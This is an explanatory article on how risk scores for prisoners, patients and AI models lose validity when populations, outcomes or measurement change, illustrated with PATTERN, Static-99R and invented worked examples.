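# Whether capability-based risk scores stay valid when what they measure changes

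## What is a capability-based risk score, and what makes it valid?

A capability-based risk score is a number or level, computed by a fixed rule from measured abilities or characteristics, that people use to estimate how likely or severe a future harm is. Prisons score inmates on their chance of reoffending, hospitals score patients on their chance of deteriorating, and regulators and AI developers have begun to score AI systems on what they could help someone do. Researchers fit the score on one set of people or systems, the development population, and others then apply it to a new set, the target population. Between fitting and use, police change what they record, treatments improve, and a new AI model may solve the old tests in a way no earlier model did.

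The US Federal Bureau of Prisons scores male prisoners on PATTERN, a tool that adds or subtracts points for age, criminal history, misconduct in custody, completed courses and similar items. A total of 5 or less puts a man at minimum risk, 6 to 39 at low, 40 to 54 at medium and 55 or more at high. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 35,136 men released in the 2019 fiscal year. Within three years, 9.6% of the minimum-risk men had a new arrest or a return to federal custody, compared with 31.4% at low risk, 58.9% at medium and 77.5% at high. Risk level also affects early release. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards it for every 30 days of successful programme work, or 15 days if they stay at minimum or low risk on both PATTERN and a companion tool for violent offences.

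The developer of a new AI model runs it on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and records the share of tasks it solves. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Developers of models in the higher-risk class have significantly more obligations. AI developers have also set themselves comparable rules based on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of AI ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards.

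The same chain runs through both cases:

| | Prisoner | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| **Indicators**: observable items that feed the score | Age, criminal history, misconduct, courses completed | Benchmark tasks solved or failed |
| **Construct**: the property behind the score, which nobody can observe directly | Propensity to reoffend | Cyber capability, for example |
| **Outcome**: the later event, as someone defines and records it | New arrest or return to federal custody within three years | Serious harm that the model causes or makes possible |
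| **Decision** | Five extra days of credit per 30 days of programme work | Extra legal duties or stronger safeguards |

### Predictive validity and construct validity

"Valid" can refer to two parts of that chain. Predictive validity is how well current scores agree with later outcomes. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes checking this by giving the test, later collecting an independent measure of the outcome, and computing the correlation. The tester doesn't need a theory of what the test measures. An employer can use a block-manipulation test if its scores predict good work, even if the employer doesn't care about that skill itself.

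Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property it is supposed to reflect. In an example Cronbach and Meehl invented, a test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to describe how well X predicts sweating. But if the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations need to be considered. X might instead measure academic ambition, in which case the correlation should change when the threat is to the student's money. A correlation of .68 with an established anxiety scale would support the tester's claim, and correlations near zero with social class and vocational aims would count against the ambition explanation.

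Using a score in a new setting requires more than a correlation, because a correlation covers only the conditions under which it was measured. Cronbach and Meehl note that a counsellor usually has to predict behaviour in situations where the correlation is unknown, and there only accumulated knowledge about the construct helps.

Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores, not to the test. Whether that meaning holds for other people and settings is then an empirical question that always remains open. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) contrasts this view with a rival account in which validity is a property of the instrument itself, for instance a causal link from the hidden property to the measurement. The practical difference is modest for a score applied to a new population, since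 a causal link that held in the development population can fail in the target population too.

Messick names two ways in which score meaning goes wrong, and both turn up in AI testing.

- *Construct underrepresentation*: the test is too narrow and misses part of the construct. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 public benchmark questions onto the capabilities in the EU AI Act's taxonomy. Evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development had no questions at all.
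- *Construct-irrelevant variance*: something other than the construct moves the score. It can push scores down, as when a history test demands so much reading that poor readers fail on history they know. It can also push them up, as when some test-takers already know the passage in a reading test. An AI model that has trained on the benchmark's questions has the same advantage, which is why Freiesleben and Zezulka make independence of test data from the tested models a condition for reading benchmark scores even in the most modest way. A cruder case, again from Caban, is a benchmark on which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks.

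Caban's paper is a single-author preprint that reports both findings secondhand, so the exact figures warrant some caution. But the result for do-nothing agents would support the same point at almost any percentage.

A score can have predictive validity without construct validity. Messick's reading-heavy test may predict job performance very well if the job also demands reading, yet still measure subject knowledge poorly. A more troubling example comes from criminal justice, where developers often train models on rearrest and then describe the result as risk of reoffending. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues object in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that arrests show racial disparities even for crimes whose prevalence differs little by race. A model that looks accurate when tested against rearrest can therefore be quite inaccurate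 at predicting crime.

A test can also measure an ability well and still fail to match an outside judgement or outcome. Cronbach and Meehl recall that psychologists first valued the Binet intelligence scale because its results tended to agree with teachers' judgements. Once other evidence had built up, psychologists no longer considered it a failure of the test if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid. In risk scoring, a test might measure a model's hacking ability perfectly and still fail to predict any recorded attack, because the developer saw the result and restricted access.

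### Ranking and probability

Predictive validity has two parts, discrimination and calibration, and most of the trouble with moving scores comes from confusing them. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is Validation?*, a guide for US criminal justice agencies, separates them. Discrimination is how well a score ranks cases that have the outcome above cases that do not. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 40 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 40% reoffend.

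The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. Pick at random one person who had the outcome and one who did not. The AUC is the chance that the first has the higher score, with ties counting half. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. PATTERN's AUC for men's general reoffending over three years is .775. (The high-risk group's reoffending rate is also 77.5%, which is a coincidence.)

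The AUC does not reflect how common the outcome is. PATTERN's tool for violent reoffending ranks men about as well as the general one, with an AUC of .770. Yet 68% of the men the general tool placed at medium or high risk reoffended, while 32% of those the violence tool placed there had a new arrest for violence. The main reason is the difference in base rate, the share of a population in which the outcome occurs. The National Institute of Justice reports base rates of 46.8% for any reoffending and 18.9% for violence.

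For calibration, the simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio: the number of outcomes that occurred, divided by the number that the predicted probabilities add up to. A ratio of 1 is right on average, and below 1 the score overpredicts. A ratio of 1 can still hide errors that cancel, too high at one end of the scale and too low at the other, so analysts also fit a line:

logit(p) = a + b × old logit

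Here p is the probability in the target population, the logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and the old logit is the logit of the probability that the score originally implied. If a = 0 and b = 1, the old probabilities are still right. When b is 1, the calibration intercept, a, changes everyone's odds by the same factor. The calibration slope, b, adjusts how spread out the predictions are. A slope below 1 means that the old predictions were too extreme, which often happens when a score fits the quirks of its development population too closely. With b = 0.5 and a = 0, an old prediction of 77.5% becomes 65%, and one of 9.6% becomes 25%.

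PATTERN's published figures can illustrate a change in the intercept alone. Suppose every man's odds of reoffending halve in a later cohort, perhaps because police make fewer arrests. Then a = ln(0.5), about −0.69, and b stays at 1.

| Risk level | Share of men | Reported three-year rate | Rate if the odds halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 10.2% | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| Low | 41.8% | 31.4% | 18.6% |
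| Medium | 24.4% | 58.9% | 41.7% |
| High | 23.6% | 77.5% | 63.3% |

The overall rate falls from 46.8% to 33.4%, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.71. The order of the four groups has not changed, and the AUC calculated from the four levels is 0.745 both before and after the shift (lower than 0.775 because the levels don't distinguish between men in the same band). An evaluator who checked only the AUC would miss the change. Unlike this shift, a fall in the slope also reduces discrimination, because people at the top and bottom of the scale then differ less in what they go on to do.

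Whether this matters depends on the decision. If a prison has 100 treatment places and wants to give them to the men at highest risk, it only needs the ranking. But if it grants extra credit to anyone whose chance of reoffending is below 45%, the medium group fails on the old figures and passes on the new ones. Using the old figures would then give the wrong answer for about a quarter of the men, even though the score ranks them as well as ever. Applying a threshold requires knowing what level of risk each score stands for. AI capability thresholds raise the same problem, since knowing that one model outranks another does not settle whether either is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

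In practice, a score that ranks people by risk can correspond to different probabilities of reoffending in different groups. Static-99R is a score for men with convictions for sexual offences. *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives a five-year sexual reoffending rate of 9.2% for a total of 4 in routine prison samples and 17.3% for the same total in a high-risk, high-need group. PATTERN ranks people well overall, but within one cohort, Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners were less likely to reoffend on the general measure than white prisoners with the same total. The National Institute of Justice therefore concludes that the tool overpredicts these groups' risk relative to white prisoners.

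### Fixed rules, expert judgement and hidden abilities

PATTERN and Static-99R are actuarial scores, meaning that a fixed rule combines the indicators and leaves the assessor no discretion. The main alternative is structured judgement (forensic psychologists call it structured professional judgement), in which experts rate a fixed list of factors and then decide the risk level themselves. They can assign different levels to two people with identical ratings if they see a reason to. Researchers have long disputed which approach predicts better. To check whether an actuarial score still means the same thing, an evaluator only has to look for changes in the world or the rule. With structured judgement, the evaluator also has to check whether the experts have started to judge differently. AI developers can use either approach. A rule that triggers safeguards at a set benchmark result is actuarial,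 while a panel that weighs benchmark results alongside expert testing before it decides is closer to structured judgement.

Item response theory addresses the earlier step from indicators to construct. It is a statistical model that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items on one scale. In its simplest form, a test-taker of ability θ solves an item of difficulty d with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d)). The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 88% when ability is two units higher. If the model fits, θ does not depend on which items were in the test, as a raw percentage does. Two groups who took different tests can therefore share a scale, as long as both took some common items, known as anchor items. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare benchmark questions to test items and AI models to test-takers, whose hidden properties researchers want to infer. METR,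 an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a related idea in its time horizon, where the time a task takes a skilled human stands in for difficulty. A well-estimated θ is a better measure of ability, but the link from ability to harm still needs its own evidence.

### Thousands of outcomes, or almost none

The two fields differ most in how much of that evidence exists. The National Institute of Justice had data on 40,293 people released from federal custody in one fiscal year, of whom 44.8%, about 18,000, reoffended within three years. With that many outcomes, an analyst can estimate a, b and the AUC closely and repeat the exercise on the next year's cohort. Estimates quickly become less precise when there are fewer outcomes. Of the 5,157 women in the same cohort, 285 had a new arrest for violence, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC is .718 to .772, compared with .765 to .776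 for the men. The institute advises caution in interpreting the women's figures.

Risk scores for AI systems rest on few systems and far fewer than 285 recorded harms. Successive models from one developer also share data and methods, so they are hardly independent cases. Suppose a score implies a 1% chance of serious harm per model, and 20 models are used without causing any. That result would be likely whether the true chance was 1% or 0.1%, and it would still occur more than a third of the time at 5%, so a calibration line can't be drawn from such data.

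Messick argued that when samples are too small for outcome studies, more weight falls on other evidence, above all the construct validity of the test and the relevance of the construct to the outcome. AI risk scores are already in that position. They need more evidence the further a claim goes beyond what was measured. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a model that succeeds on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It takes little more evidence to expect that the model will succeed on textbook linear algebra, but much more to conclude that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Inferring the probability of a harm that has rarely or never happened from a benchmark result takes even more, because that probability also depends on who uses the model, for what, and who tries to stop them.

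## What exactly can change, and what does each change do to a score?

A score can lose accuracy after its development in four ways. The mix of people or systems it covers can change. The outcome can become more or less common at every score. An agency can redefine the outcome. The indicators can change meaning, so that the same score no longer reflects the same level of the construct. People often call all four "drift", but the first may need no repair, and the others need different repairs.

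To distinguish the kinds of change, let X be the score, or the indicators behind it, and let Y be the outcome. P(X) is the share of cases at each score. P(Y given X) is the chance of the outcome among cases with a particular score.

| Change | What moves | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases changes | P(X) | Covariate shift |
| The outcome becomes rarer or commoner | P(Y given X) | Concept drift |
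| Someone redefines the outcome | The definition of Y, and P(Y given X) with it | Also concept drift |
| The indicators come to mean something else | The relation between X and the construct | Measurement non-invariance |

The first two names come from machine learning, where writers have used them loosely. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collects published definitions of covariate shift. Some require P(Y given X) to stay fixed, one requires it to change, and others don't mention it. The paper defines covariate shift as a change in P(X) while P(Y given X) stays fixed. When the indicators come before the outcome, concept drift, which the paper renames concept shift, is a change in P(Y given X) while P(X) stays fixed. This scheme doesn't separate a real change in how often something happens from a change in what counts as it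 happening, and that difference matters a great deal for a risk score.

### An invented score for 1,000 people

Suppose a prison service sorts 1,000 people into three risk bands on release. In the low band, 30 of 600 people reoffend (5%), in the medium band 45 of 300 (15%), and in the high band 40 of 100 (40%). In total, 115 people reoffend and 885 don't.

The AUC is based on pairing each of the 115 people who reoffended with each of the 885 who did not, which gives 101,775 pairs. The score ranks a pair correctly if the person who reoffended is in the higher band. The 40 reoffenders in the high band each outrank 825 people, and the 45 in the medium band each outrank 570, for 58,650 correct pairs. Another 30,975 pairs are ties and count half. The AUC is therefore (58,650 + 15,487.5) / 101,775, or 0.73.

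The table shows the result of each change. "Expected" is the number of events predicted by applying the original 5%, 15% and 40% to the people now in each band. The calibration slope comes from refitting the line from the previous section.

| | People (low / medium / high) | Outcome rates | Events | Observed-to-expected | AUC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 / 300 / 100 | 5% / 15% / 40% | 115 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
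| New mix | 100 / 600 / 300 | 5% / 15% / 40% | 215 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| Case A: odds halve | 600 / 300 / 100 | 2.6% / 8.1% / 25% | 65 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| Case B: wider outcome | 600 / 300 / 100 | 14.5% / 23.5% / 46% | 204 | 1.77 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| Case C: scores rise, risk does not | 300 / 450 / 250 | 5% / 8.3% / 25% | 115 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.8 |

### The mix of cases changes

If courts stop sending most low-risk people to prison, the next 1,000 releases might include 100 low-risk, 600 medium-risk and 300 high-risk people. People in each band behave as before, so the old rates correctly predict 5 + 90 + 120 = 215 events. But the AUC drops to 0.68, because most of the people who don't reoffend are now in the medium band, and the score can't separate them from the 90 reoffenders there. An evaluator who tracked only the AUC would report that the score had deteriorated, even though the probability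 for each band was still right.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves a general version of this. If only P(X) changes, a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated, as long as the new cases fall within the range of the old ones. (A new AI model that scores above every earlier one is outside that guarantee.) His theorem suits prognosis, where present characteristics lead to a later event. In diagnosis the direction is reversed, since the disease causes the symptoms. If a disease becomes commoner but looks the same in the patients who have it, the AUC holds and calibration fails.

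He checked the idea against 1,170 validation studies of cardiovascular models. The variance of the relative change in AUC between the original study and the later one was about 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1), which agrees with the theory. But only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, and the data included no measures of calibration, so he couldn't test the claim that matters most for risk thresholds.

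Most risk scores are prognoses, but van Amsterdam also describes a third arrangement, in which a hidden factor drives both the indicators and the outcome. For example, yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. When the hidden factor becomes more or less common, both the AUC and calibration can change. Capability-based risk scores often fit this pattern, because the construct is supposed to produce both the test results and the harm.

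How much calibration suffers then depends partly on how noisy the score is. A standard formula, which Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, uses for comparing individuals, gives the best estimate of a person's true score as

reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. With a reliability of 0.8 and a group average of 50, someone who scores 70 has an expected true score of 66. If the group average rises to 60, the expected true score for someone who scores 70 rises to 68. With a reliability of 0.95, it rises only from 69 to 69.5. So a change in the group being tested can change what a score means even if the test works exactly as before, but the effect is small when reliability is high.

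Sometimes the data behind a score has the wrong mix of people from the start. Developers of pretrial scores see rearrests only for defendants whom a judge released, and lenders see defaults only on loans they approved. Coston and colleagues cite work on stop-and-frisk data from New York in which a model's error rates showed no disparities among the people police had stopped but significant disparities across all residents. Testing the model on more stopped people would not have revealed the disparities across all residents.

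### The outcome becomes rarer or commoner

In Case A, the odds of reoffending halve in every band, as in the PATTERN illustration. In the high band, the odds fall from 0.667 to 0.333, so the rate falls from 40% to 25%. The rate falls to 8.1% in the medium band and 2.6% in the low band. That gives about 65 events in total (15.4 in the low band, 24.3 in the medium and 25 in the high), compared with the 115 expected at the old rates.

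The ranking stays the same. The AUC rises a little because halving the odds removes almost half of the events in the low band but only three-eighths of those in the high band, so the remaining events are slightly more concentrated in the high band. An evaluator would see the same number of people in each band as before, fewer events in every band, and a calibration slope of 1.

None of this explains why events fell. People may be committing fewer crimes, police may be making fewer arrests for the same crimes, or the way an agency acts on cases may be changing the outcomes. Coston and colleagues give an example from child welfare, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. Some investigated families received services that reduced the danger to the child. A model trained on those outcomes would rate similar families as low risk, and an agency that followed it would screen out the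 families most likely to benefit from services. In that setting, P(Y given X) stays the same only while the agency keeps making decisions as it did when the data were collected.

### Someone redefines the outcome

For Case B, suppose the prison service starts to count a missed appointment with a supervising officer as reoffending. Ten percent of people in every band miss one, regardless of whether they commit a crime. A person now avoids the outcome only by avoiding both events, so

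P(new Y given X) = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − P(old Y given X))

The low band rises from 5% to 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5%, the medium band to 23.5% and the high band to 46%. Events rise from 115 to about 204, 1.77 times the expected number.

Unlike Case A, this change also makes the score worse at ranking people. The extra events are spread across the bands roughly in proportion to band size, so 57 of the 88.5 come from people the score placed in the low band. The AUC drops to 0.63 and the slope to 0.6. The low band's observed event rate almost triples, while the high band's rises by about a seventh.

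That uneven pattern is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the definition changed, because a real new hazard that affected everyone equally would produce the same numbers. If the records separate arrests from missed appointments, the evaluator can find out which happened by recounting under the old definition. In Case B, the old count still gives 115 events and an AUC of 0.73, so the score predicts its original outcome as well as before.

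Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that California has expanded its safety reporting for self-driving cars beyond the old disengagement reports, so comparisons between data from before and after the change have to allow for what companies had to report in each period.

### The indicators come to mean something else

In Case C, the records change but people's behaviour and the outcome do not. Suppose police begin to record minor incidents that they used to settle with a warning, and the extra entries move half of the low band up to medium and half of the medium band up to high. There are still 115 events.

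The high band now contains its original 100 people, of whom 40 reoffend, and 150 from the medium band, of whom 22.5 reoffend, so its rate is 62.5 out of 250, or 25%. The medium band now has 150 people at the old medium rate and 300 at the old low rate, for a combined rate of 8.3%. The original rates predict that 182.5 people in the new bands will reoffend (15 in the low band, 67.5 in the medium and 100 in the high), so the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.63. The AUC falls to 0.69.

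The high band's rate is 25% in both Case A and Case C, so you can't tell from that figure alone whether reoffending fell or record-keeping increased. The band sizes distinguish the two cases, as does the total number of events, which fell in Case A and stayed the same in Case C.

But reoffending takes years to observe, and until then an evaluator has only P(X). Judged on P(X) alone, Case C looks like a change of mix, because both put more people in the high band. If the mix has changed, the prison service is right to treat more people as high risk. In Case C, it would be giving 150 extra people the restrictions or treatment meant for a group with a 40% reoffending rate, when their own rate is 15%.

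Even complete outcome data may not settle it. A cohort that really is more inclined to crime, but is supervised well enough to cut the rate at each level, could produce exactly the bands and rates of Case C. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention changes in which both P(X) and P(Y given X) move, but set them aside because they considered them impossible to solve. Some evidence about the construct has to come from outside X and Y.

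Psychologists look for part of that evidence by testing measurement invariance. A test is invariant if people with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. If θ is the level of the construct, then

P(X given θ and group) = P(X given θ)

The groups can be two populations or the same population at two dates. Measurement non-invariance means that this equation fails, as it does in Case C, where people with an unchanged propensity to reoffend score higher than before. Blanco-Canitrot, Alvarado and Ondé (2018), in *Consequences of Disregarding Metric Invariance on Diagnosis and Prognosis Using Psychological Tests*, stress that invariance comes in degrees. Analysts usually work from a simple model of each item:

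item score = τ + λθ + noise

The intercept τ is the average score of someone at θ = 0, and the loading λ is how strongly the item's score depends on the construct. Configural invariance requires the same items to load on the same constructs in each group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. A recording change that raises everyone's score without changing their θ breaks scalar invariance.

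*Assessing the Dimensional Structure and Measurement Invariance of STABLE-2007 Scores* (Ditchfield, Azizian and colleagues, 2026) applied these steps to a risk instrument already in use. Assessors use the STABLE-2007 to rate men with convictions for sexual offences on 13 items, such as impulsive acts and hostility toward women. The study used repeated ratings of 873 men on parole in California and found preliminary support for the same two factors, antisociality and atypical sexuality, at up to four points in time. The average total fell from 6.60 at the first rating to 5.63 at the second, and an invariant structure makes it more reasonable to read that fall as a change in the men. There is less evidence for the later ratings, because only 171 of the men had four.

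A test that is invariant, meaning that it measures two groups in the same way, may not predict an outcome in the same way for both. Sočan cites a theorem by the psychometrician Roger Millsap that a test can do both only under narrow conditions. *Measurement invariance versus selection invariance* contains a related result for tests with a cut-off. If two groups differ in their average level but not in their spread, an invariant test will correctly identify a larger share of the truly high cases in the group with the higher average. An evaluator therefore needs to check measurement and prediction separately.

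### What a score's own statistics can miss

Test developers routinely monitor whether raters agree, whether items correlate with each other and whether the distribution of scores is stable. They can calculate all of these without outcome data. In Cases A and B nothing about X changes, so these statistics would stay the same while the observed-to-expected ratio went to 0.56 or 1.77.

An invariance test can miss Case C, even though the indicators themselves have changed. Suppose every intercept rises in proportion to the item's loading, so that τ becomes τ + cλ for some constant c. The item score is then τ + λ(θ + c) + noise, which is also what the model would give if everyone's θ had risen by c. The test can therefore detect a shift only if it affects some items more than their loadings would imply. If the California assessors had become more lenient on every item in proportion to its loading,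 the STABLE-2007 would still have passed.

English-language testing has a similar problem. Universities use tests such as TOEFL and IELTS to judge whether applicants can study in English. Applicants take these tests without help, but Gui (2026) points out in *When the Target Domain Changes* that students now read, draft, translate and summarise with AI tools.

Gui examines what the scores mean, whereas much of the public discussion treats AI use as cheating. In Gui's definition, AI-mediated construct drift occurs when AI changes the abilities a setting demands while the test's tasks, scoring rules and interpretation still assume unaided performance.

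Gui describes three features of this drift. It develops over time, so a test that once matched its setting can stop matching it without any flaw in the original design. Standard monitoring can miss it, because two raters who apply the same outdated scoring rules will still agree, and a test will still correlate with other tests that share its assumptions. It is also systemic, because the choice of tasks, the scoring and the admissions decision all depend on a description of the setting that is now out of date. Gui excludes changes in item difficulty and loss of measurement invariance from the definition, so the test may still measure unaided English as well as it ever did. Case B is the closest match in the invented example, except that with this drift nobody announces a new outcome.

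Gui makes a conceptual argument, presents no new data, and calls the drift a hypothesis. It is unclear whether unaided scores have become worse at predicting how students cope. They may not have, since a student still needs good English to notice that an AI summary is wrong. A decline would also be hard to detect, because scores were only weakly related to how students coped before AI arrived. Gui cites a study at a UK university in which Duolingo English Test scores predicted some postgraduate results but had weaker or no links with results in some undergraduate groups.

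The argument's logic also applies to other kinds of score, because statistics that leave out the outcome can't reveal a change in how the score relates to it. But the evidence that students' work has changed is not evidence that reoffending or cyberattacks have changed.

### When the new definition is better

Some apparent drift is deliberate improvement. Gui discusses the work of Xi, another language-testing researcher, who proposes widening the definition of communicative competence to include using AI tools and judging their output. On that view, a test should change as academic life changes rather than hold the old construct fixed.

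Gui worries that what such a test measures can expand without anyone deciding that it should, which is called construct creep. International applicants would have to prove their skill with AI tools, while native speakers entering the same courses would not. Gui would separate three constructs: unaided English, academic communication in English with AI support, and a general readiness to work with AI that applies to every student.

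The definition of the outcome can improve in the same way. Coston and colleagues note that developers in health care have used medical costs as a stand-in for health, which underestimated how ill Black patients were because those patients received worse care. Replacing costs with a direct measure of illness would change Y, and an old score might well look less accurate against the new outcome, but that would be no reason to go back to costs. Similarly, whether missed appointments belong in the outcome in Case B depends on what the prison service wants to prevent, not on the fall in AUC from 0.73 to 0.63.

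A better definition still needs its own outcome rates. If the prison service adopts the wider outcome but keeps quoting 5% for the low band, it understates that band's risk by almost ten percentage points.

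## Do scores fitted on past groups of people keep predicting?

A score can lose accuracy even when the definition of the outcome stays the same, because the people it is applied to come from a different decade or country than the people it was fitted on. Static-99 is the most extensively studied actuarial score for sexual reoffending. R. Karl Hanson and David Thornton published it in 2000, and its developers have since changed how many points it gives for age and revised its probabilities several times. The current version, Static-99R, has ten items.

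| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age at release | 1 (under 35), 0 (35 to 39), −1 (40 to 59), −3 (60 and over) |
| Never lived with a partner for two years | 1 |
| Conviction for non-sexual violence alongside the current sexual offence | 1 |
| Earlier conviction for non-sexual violence | 1 |
| Earlier charges or convictions for sexual offences | 0 to 3 |
| Four or more earlier sentencing dates | 1 |
| Any conviction for a sexual offence without physical contact | 1 |
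| Any victim outside the family | 1 |
| Any victim who was a stranger | 1 |
| Any male victim | 1 |

On the revised Static-99, a 30-year-old man scores 4 if he has one earlier conviction for a sexual offence, his victim was a stranger and he has no other risk factors. A 60-year-old man with the same history scores 0. Both would score 3 on the original Static-99, whose only age item added one point for men under 25.

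### Why the first probabilities stopped fitting

The original probabilities came from three Canadian samples and one British sample, mostly of men released in the 1970s. By 2008 the developers had found that these probabilities did not hold in newer samples. For men with a score of 7, the original norms gave a five-year reoffending rate of 39%, and the 2008 revision gave 27%.

The developers' explanation was that sexual reoffending had fallen in Canada and the United States. That is plausible, but their own data suggest that the way samples were selected also mattered. *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* (Helmus, Thornton and colleagues, 2011) combined 24 samples with 8,390 men from eight countries. In one sample of Canadian federal prisoners released between 1976 and 1994, 3.7% reoffended sexually within five years, compared with 9.2% in another sample released between 1995 and 2004.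 (The later study counted charges and the earlier one only convictions, which may explain some of the gap.) The highest rates were mostly in samples selected for high risk. For example, 24.7% of men whom Massachusetts had evaluated for indefinite civil commitment reoffended within five years.

An earlier analysis by Helmus had found no consistent effect of release period. The type of sample explained most of the variation. Some samples were "routine", meaning a fairly ordinary cross-section of convicted men, and others were preselected in some way. The old norms may therefore have failed partly because of which men they covered, not only when those men left prison.

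### New points for age

The developers also found a problem that more recent data alone would not have fixed. Among men with the same Static-99 score, the reoffending rate was about 2% lower for each additional year of age. Prison populations were ageing, so the tool overestimated the risk of a growing share of the men it scored.

To fix this, the team used the 5,714 men with less than ten years of follow-up to derive new age points, and kept 2,392 men with longer follow-up to test them. One point on Static-99 corresponds to about a 1.33-fold change in risk, so they used that ratio to convert differences in risk between age groups into points. Men aged 35 to 39 had a five-year rate of 10.3%. Relative to them, an age band with a rate of 13.7% would get one extra point (10.3 × 1.33), and one with 5.8% would get two fewer (10.3 / 1.33²). That comparison alone exaggerates the effect of age, because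 older men also tend to score lower on the other items, so the team ran regressions that held the rest of the score constant.

Two of the researchers analysed the development data separately and got slightly different weights. They chose the set that did better on six of seven statistical indicators, though the differences were trivial.

The new weights barely changed the ranking. In the test group, the five-year AUC rose from .713 to .720, a difference that could easily be chance. Calibration for older men improved much more. Of 313 men in their sixties, 9 reoffended, while Static-99 had predicted 27.5 (an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.33) and Static-99R predicted 13.4 (0.67). Among all men aged 50 and over, 64 reoffended, while Static-99 had predicted 93.4 and Static-99R predicted 64.2. *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* calculates this last comparison on the full sample, which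 includes the men used to derive the new weights, so the close match overstates how well Static-99R predicts.

The same figures show how a score can lose calibration even when nobody's behaviour changes. The old Static-99 was right on average across all ages because it slightly underpredicted for younger men and overpredicted for older ones. Men of 50 and over made up 18% of the sample. If their share doubled and every age group behaved as before, the overall observed-to-expected ratio would fall from 1.00 to 0.94. The change in the age mix would damage calibration because the score left out most of the effect of age.

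The repair also worked only for the outcome it was designed for. When the team used Static-99R to predict violent reoffending, the predicted number of reoffenders among men in their fifties was 76.4, but the actual number was 51.

### Do base rates move while the ranking stays put?

Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative-risk differences implied by Static-99R scores?* summarises a study in which Lee and Hanson (2021) tested this directly on 12 routine samples with 7,224 men. For each sample, they estimated the five-year reoffending rate at the median score of 2 and how steeply the odds of reoffending rose with each extra point. As they predicted, the rates at that score varied between samples by more than chance would produce, but the steepness did not.

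Their updated norms show the same pattern over time. The five-year rate fell from 5.6% in the 2016 norms to 4.6% at a score of 2, and from 20.5% to 17.6% at a score of 6. The odds fell by 19% at the lower score and 17% at the higher one, so almost all of the change is in the intercept. Lee and Hanson doubt that a shift of this size would alter many decisions, because the choice of comparison group matters much more. In the 2016 norms, the rate for a score of 2 is 11.3% rather than 5.6% in samples preselected for high risk.

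However, twelve samples could easily miss a moderate difference in steepness, and all twelve were routine. The two sets of norms in the evaluators' workbook by Helmus and colleagues suggest that steepness does differ outside routine samples. In the high-risk group, the log odds of reoffending rise by about 0.25 per point, compared with 0.37 in routine samples. The two groups' probabilities of reoffending are far apart at a score of 2 but almost identical at 10 (48.4% and 48.7%). A user who applied the routine probabilities to a high-risk group and corrected only the intercept would still overstate how steeply the odds rise with the score.

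Helmus and Thornton (2015), in *Stability and Predictive and Incremental Accuracy of the Individual Items of Static-99R*, examined the scale's individual items in 22 samples totaling 8,053 men. Nearly every item predicted reoffending, but the accuracy of about half of them varied across samples by more than chance. The variation was mostly in how strongly an item predicted reoffending, and the direction rarely reversed. Accuracy often differed by country, though not in the same direction for every item. Items also tended to distinguish reoffenders from non-reoffenders less well in preselected samples.

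A total score can predict more consistently than its individual items, since an item that predicts less well in one country may be offset by another that predicts better. This offers some protection against change, as long as the items don't all weaken together. It doesn't stop the base rate from changing, however. Helmus and Thornton cite earlier work in which the predicted rate for a score of 2 ranged from 3% in some samples to 20% in others.

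### Norway and Sweden

Norway is a useful place to test a risk score because its prison service does not use them routinely, so the scores can't have influenced how anyone treated the men in the study. Sandbukt, Skardhamar and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Static-99R as a Global Screen*, scored 858 men released between 2010 and 2014. Over an average follow-up of about six years, 29 of them (3.4%) received a new sentence for a sexual offence. The AUC was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.84). Of the 224 men with scores of 4 or more, 7.6% received such a sentence, compared with 1.9% of the rest.

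The Norwegian team did not check calibration against the norms, but they published the number of men at each score. Applying the workbook's routine five-year rates to those numbers gives about 52 expected reoffenders. The ratio of observed to expected reoffenders is about 0.56, with a rough 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.80. The increase in risk with each point was still consistent with the routine sample, as the log odds of reoffending rose by 0.48 per point and the routine figure of 0.37 is within the margin of error.

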